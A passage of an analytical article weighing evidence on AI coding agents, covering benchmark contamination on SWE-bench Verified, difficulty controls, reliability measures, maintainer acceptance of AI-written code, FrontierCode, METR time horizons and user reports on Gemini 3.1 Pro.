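Mercor's results on 50 new tasks for SWE-bench Verified initially seem to be stronger evidence of memorization, because the models' scores changed by different amounts. Mercor reports that Claude Fable 5 dropped from 95.9% to 78.7%, while GPT-5.6 Terra went from 77.8% to 78.7% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 82.9% to 82.7%. If the new tasks were no harder for the latter two models, Fable 5's 17-point drop would need an explanation other than difficulty.

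The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Vals AI, also using mini-SWE-agent, measured GPT-5.6 Terra at 95.4% on the public tasks, 17.6 points above Mercor's figure. Measured from Vals AI's score, Terra fell by 16.7 points on the new tasks, about as much as Fable 5. Second, Mercor's overview lists only the five models that did best on the new tasks. A model with a modest public score appears there only if it did unusually well on the new ones, so the list favours models whose scores barely fell. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could be an example, especially as chance alone can move a score on 50 tasks by 5 points or more.

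Mercor sells training data such as "SWE Bench Extension" and "Terminal Bench Pro", so it benefits when large score drops make public benchmarks look outdated. That is a reason to ask for a control, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the scores.

### Separating memory from difficulty

A model's fall from old tasks to new ones has two main parts, apart from chance and changes in the test conditions:

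$$\text{fall} = h + m$$

Here *h* is the number of points the model loses because the new tasks are harder, and *m* is the number of points that memory added to its old score. The fall alone doesn't determine both. A 36-point fall could come entirely from harder tasks (*h* = 36, *m* = 0) or entirely from memory (*h* = 0, *m* = 36). If the new tasks are easier, *h* is negative and memory could have added more points than the model lost.

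Comparing two models helps, because

$$\text{fall}_A - \text{fall}_B = (h_A - h_B) + (m_A - m_B)$$

If the new tasks are harder by the same amount for both models, the first bracket is zero and the rest is the difference in memory, which is what matters for a ranking. The weak point is the assumption that *h* is the same for both models.

A good control is a model that can't have seen either set of tasks. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, this could be the August 2025 version of GPT-5, because the benchmark's maintainers released version 2.0 three months later. If the tasks weren't public before then, any fall in GPT-5's score from the 89 public tasks to Mercor's 99 would be due to difficulty. If GPT-5 scored the same on both sets, the later models' large falls would be strong evidence that they had memorized the public tasks. Mercor could also use experienced programmers who had seen neither set as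 a control, by timing them on a sample of each.

The control model's fall can't simply be subtracted from another model's, because equally harder tasks cost models different numbers of points. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, handles this by giving each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *b*:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Suppose neither of two models has memorised any tasks, and every new task is 1.8 units harder than the old ones. A model that solved 85% of the old tasks would solve 48% of the new ones, a fall of 37 points. A weaker model that solved 40% would drop to 10%, a fall of 30 points. Comparing only the falls would make it look as if memorisation had added 7 points to the stronger model's old score.

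Researchers have tried to estimate a task's difficulty without running any models on it, which would reduce the compute such controls need. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts which coding tasks an agent will solve, and its predictions are better when they use the code, the tests and the gold patch as well as the issue. But in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), the correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was only 0.225 on kinds of tasks that the predictor hadn't been trained on. Predictions this weak can't replace a control model when a company like Mercor writes tasks in a new way.

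Chen and colleagues disguised the old tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which avoids the problem of matching tasks for difficulty. Their design would be the most convincing tried so far if it included more tasks newer than the model, to check that the disguise doesn't itself hurt performance.

### When the order changes

A set of tasks that is simply harder for every model can lower their scores but can't change their ranks, so a change in rank seems to be better evidence of memorization than a fall in score. But chance can reorder models with similar scores. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the score differences between neighbours among the ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified are smaller than the errors in the benchmark's tests. Correcting those errors changed the order of neighbours no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's successes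 did.

Models can also be strong on different tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on new tasks that experts had written in unfamiliar codebases. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led, but their scores differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six. Which model leads therefore depends partly on which tasks the experts write. On SWE-rebench, which used new tasks in both months, GLM-5 was 5.0 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 in January and 2.8 points ahead in February.

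Gemini 3.1 Pro's most striking change of rank came on DeepSWE, a Datacurve benchmark that uses new problems written for real projects instead of old fixes. In one example from *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, the agent has to extend a programming language so that users can take every second or third item from a list. The prompts are brief, and the solutions need about 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-bench Pro. In the launch results, which *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents* reproduces, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 10% ± 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 32% ± 4 and GPT-5.4 solved 56% ± 5, all in mini-SWE-agent.

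Gemini and Sonnet scored within 1.4 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified in the same harness. Memory of old fixes probably doesn't explain the 22-point gap on DeepSWE, because the two models were also close on SWE-rebench's fresh bugs, where Gemini led by 1.6. The two fresh sets differ mainly in the kind of work, since SWE-rebench consists of ordinary bug repairs while DeepSWE requires large additions from a short description. Gemini may also have run at a lower thinking level on DeepSWE, since the results list a level for Sonnet and GPT-5.4 but not for Gemini.

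Gemini 3.1 Pro also trailed on other tests of demanding coding work, as it did on DeepSWE. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* tests agents on difficult questions about how a large codebase works. In mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.4 scored 36.3, Opus 4.6 scored 30 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.5. On MirrorCode, another coding benchmark that Epoch AI tracks, Opus 4.6 scored 33% and Gemini scored 9%. Opus had also scored well ahead of Gemini on Scale AI's private SWE-bench Pro tasks.

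Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore seems to match the Claude models on short repairs, old or new, but to fall behind on longer and less clearly specified work. SWE-bench Verified has only 45 tasks of more than an hour, so it was unlikely to reveal this difference. In Vals AI's runs, Gemini and Opus 4.6 each solved 19 of the 45.

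## Reliability, mergeable code and users' reports

Google's table doesn't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro can solve the same task consistently or whether a company's programmers would accept its code, both of which matter to companies that use agents. Outside researchers have studied both questions, and users have reported how the model performed on their own work.

### Repeated runs

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where a good average isn't enough. The researchers, from Princeton University, measured four things:

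- Consistency is how similar an agent's repeated attempts at a task are in their outcome, their actions and the resources they use.
- Robustness is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions change. The researchers made tools fail, changed the format of the data and reworded the instructions.
- Predictability is how well the agent's confidence matches its results. After each task, the agent rates how likely it is to have succeeded.
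- Safety depends on how often the agent breaks a rule, for example by refunding the wrong amount, and on how serious the breach is. A judge model decides both.

For outcomes, the consistency score is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p*ₜ is the share of attempts at task *t* that succeed. A task that the agent always solves or always fails adds 1 to the sum, and a task that it solves half the time adds nothing. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of it because an average could hide a rare disaster.

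They used two benchmarks. One is the airline part of τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench, without the 24 tasks in which other researchers had found errors. That left 26. The other is GAIA, 165 tasks for a general assistant that involve web research, files and reasoning in several steps. The group's dashboard, Princeton HAL, lists these results for Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Measure | τ-bench airline | GAIA |
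|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.1% | 76.2% |
| Overall reliability | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Consistency | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Consistency of outcomes only | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Predictability | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Robustness | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Robustness to reworded instructions only | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Safety | 0.97 | 1.00 |

An accuracy of 82.1% on 26 tasks fits 64 successes in 78 attempts, or three runs per task, although the paper describes five. With three runs, an outcome score of 0.79 means that six tasks had mixed results. Gemini 3.1 Pro must have solved 24 or 25 of the tasks at least once, but only 18 or 19 (about 70%) every time. The January results on APEX-Agents had a similar gap between what models could do once and what they could do in all eight attempts.

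According to thezvi's summary, Google also found Gemini 3.1 Pro inconsistent in its own safety tests. The company reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro in machine-learning research, but judged the model's performance too uneven to reach the company's threshold for concern.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictability scores make its confidence ratings look more informative than they were. It scored 0.83 on the airline tasks. An agent with the same 82% accuracy would score 0.82 by always claiming to be certain and 0.85 by always giving its confidence as 82%. On GAIA, Gemini scored 0.78, while a fixed rating of 76% would have earned 0.82. Its confidence also did little to separate successes from failures on the airline tasks. In pairs of one success and one failure, it was more confident about the success only 57% of the time, so a supervisor couldn't have used the ratings to decide which cases to check. On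 GAIA the figure was 72%, which is more useful.

The model kept 98% of its accuracy on the airline tasks when some tool calls returned errors. Rewording the instructions with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, lowered its accuracy more, to about 69% on the airline tasks and 66% on GAIA. Some paraphrases may have changed the meaning slightly, but customers also word the same request in different ways.

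The study's 15 models include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, released shortly before Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, released shortly after. Rabanser and colleagues found that the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had similar overall reliability, so Gemini's 0.86 is not unusual among them. On both benchmarks, the Claude models' confidence matched their results more closely.

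Reliability improved only slightly from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy on GAIA rose from 52.5% to 76.2%, while overall reliability rose from 0.78 to 0.82. Some of the rise in reliability comes from accuracy alone, because an agent that is always confident gets a better predictability score when it is more accurate. Small samples limit the airline results, since each task is worth almost 4 points of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one harness per benchmark, and another might produce different results.

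### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Hidden tests check whether a repair works, but the programmers who maintain a project also care about how it is written. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written changes to their projects (METR, 2026). The changes were for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, but not Gemini 3.1 Pro.

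The maintainers didn't know who had written a change. They either accepted it or asked for revisions, and gave a reason. As a control, METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, although the projects had merged them all years before. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

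Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Some rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, consistent with the studies of wrong repairs that pass SWE-bench's tests. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

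METR's margins understate the uncertainty in the adjustment because they leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure is based on 47 human repairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The model in METR's example would then have an adjusted score between 42% and 62%.

Maintainers in the study may have recognised some of the human repairs, which would make the AI changes look worse by comparison. The agents also had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would revise the code after a review. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which removed a common reason for rejecting the agents' code. METR doesn't conclude that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompts might fix many of the faults.

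The finding most relevant to Gemini 3.1 Pro is that GPT-5 had considerably more changes rejected for poor code quality than the Anthropic models did. Two models can therefore tie on SWE-bench Verified, as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did, and still differ in how much of their code a project would accept.

### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around whether maintainers would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes its first version, from June. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for 36 projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They divided the criteria for a good change into blockers, which it must meet for them to merge it, and lesser criteria such as readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all criteria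 that it meets.

Some of the checks have no counterpart in SWE-bench. If an agent writes a test for a bug, the grader runs that test on the unfixed code, and the test must fail. Another check limits which files the agent may touch and how much it may change. When a correct solution uses a different function name from the reference, a language model adapts the hidden tests to match.

One task shows how strict a blocker can be. The agent has to add a function called `LOG_WARNING` to a C++ project and use it for every warning. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if a programmer later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, only the first line would go to the new destination. Opus's solution therefore fails. An experienced reviewer might well insist on using the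 function for every line. This is also the kind of unstated requirement that OpenAI's engineers objected to in SWE-bench Verified, except that here the agent could foresee the problem by reading the code.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7% on the 50 hardest tasks, behind Opus 4.8 at 13.4% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3% but ahead of the other models. Both models ahead of it were newer, and the 1.6-point gap to GPT-5.5 is too small to mean much on 50 tasks. The 4.7% is not an estimate of how often the model writes acceptable code, because it covers only the hardest tasks. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, scored 3.8% on these tasks but 37% on all 150.

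Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed on 27 October, with tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes the bug described in the prompt also fixes the same bug in a neighbouring part of the code. Cognition compared eight newer models on the two versions, but not Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 45.5%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 26.3%, 19 points behind Opus 5.5, compared with a gap of 7 points on version 1.1. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the highest score in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

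Cognition keeps the tasks private, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the criteria. The harness also varies between models. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* mentions Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin, so the harness may account for part of the difference between two models' scores.

### How long a task it can finish

METR also estimates a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. It is not how long an agent can work alone, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs each task six times and fits a curve that predicts success from human working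 time. It also uses the curve to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

METR added Gemini 3.1 Pro in April 2026. The figures below come from METR's data file, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
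| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |

Opus 4.6 has nearly twice Gemini's horizon at 50% but a slightly shorter one at 80%. The fitted curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where *t* is the human working time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. From the two horizons, *k* is about 0.96 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.59 for Opus 4.6. On a task of one hour, the curves predict success rates of 86% for Gemini and 81% for Opus. On a task of eight hours they predict 45% and 56%. The curves cross at a little over two hours.

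That would fit Gemini's record of matching Claude on short repairs, old and new, and falling behind on longer work, but the intervals overlap too much for the data to establish it. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a human eight hours or more (METR, January 2026 update). Cotra, who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guessed than measured, and she doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus literally.

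The public tasks, about 15% of the total, give a more specific reason to doubt Opus's lead. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that leaving these tasks out made little difference to most models but cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, which would bring it to about 7 hours. High scores on one group of tasks, RE-Bench, caused most of the difference. METR also found that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

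Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon of 6.4 hours comes from METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The humans who set the times were new to the code, as a freelancer would be, and someone who knows the project would often be faster. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the model can take over most of a programmer's working day. Horizons have since grown. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours in November, on a new and harder set of tasks.

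### What users reported

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to Gemini 3.1 Pro in the weeks after its release. He wrote that it scored very well on benchmarks and that most people tried it briefly and concluded, "It's a Gemini model."

Several users were impressed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. One said it quickly solved a problem that Opus 4.6 had struggled with. Another, who used it for physics, complained about its knowledge of string theory but praised it for finding bugs in his code. Eleanor Berger called it very smart and better at using tools than earlier Gemini models, though she found its taste in coding odd. Others praised its animations, interface designs, handwriting transcription and handling of long texts.

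The complaints were mostly about longer work. Aldo Cortesi spent five hours with the model in Google's Gemini CLI harness and judged it worse than Claude or Codex at both planning and writing code. Dominik Lukes found it powerful for single answers but "too wilful and headlong" for agent work on a large codebase. The user whose problem it had solved quickly also saw it garble code changes and ignore instructions. Petr Baudis described replies that were empty or repeated the word "Done" thousands of times. One user noticed no change from Gemini 3 Pro.

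These people are not a fair sample of programmers. They chose to post in public, and satisfied users with nothing to add probably did not. Mowshowitz, who pays for Google's most expensive plan but almost never uses it, then chose which posts to include. Many of the people he quoted already used Claude or Codex every day and were familiar with how those tools behave. Some never tried the new model properly, and one said that past disappointments with Gemini had put it at the bottom of his list.

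Berger reported that errors and usage limits kept most users from doing serious agent work in the first days after launch, so they mainly tried single requests, for which the model got its best reviews. Some of the angry complaints were about Gemini CLI, which one user called flaky. However, the model later scored about the same on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Gemini CLI as in Terminus-2, so the harness is unlikely to explain all the complaints about the model's planning and coding.

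The users' reports deserve some weight because they match later measurements that the users couldn't have known about. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far below Claude Sonnet 4.6 on DeepSWE's large coding tasks. The users described the same kind of work, in which the agent has to infer what someone wants and keep to it for hours. Their reports don't establish how common the experience was. Records of how often programmers keep, rewrite or undo an agent's changes would be better evidence of that, because they would include people who never post.
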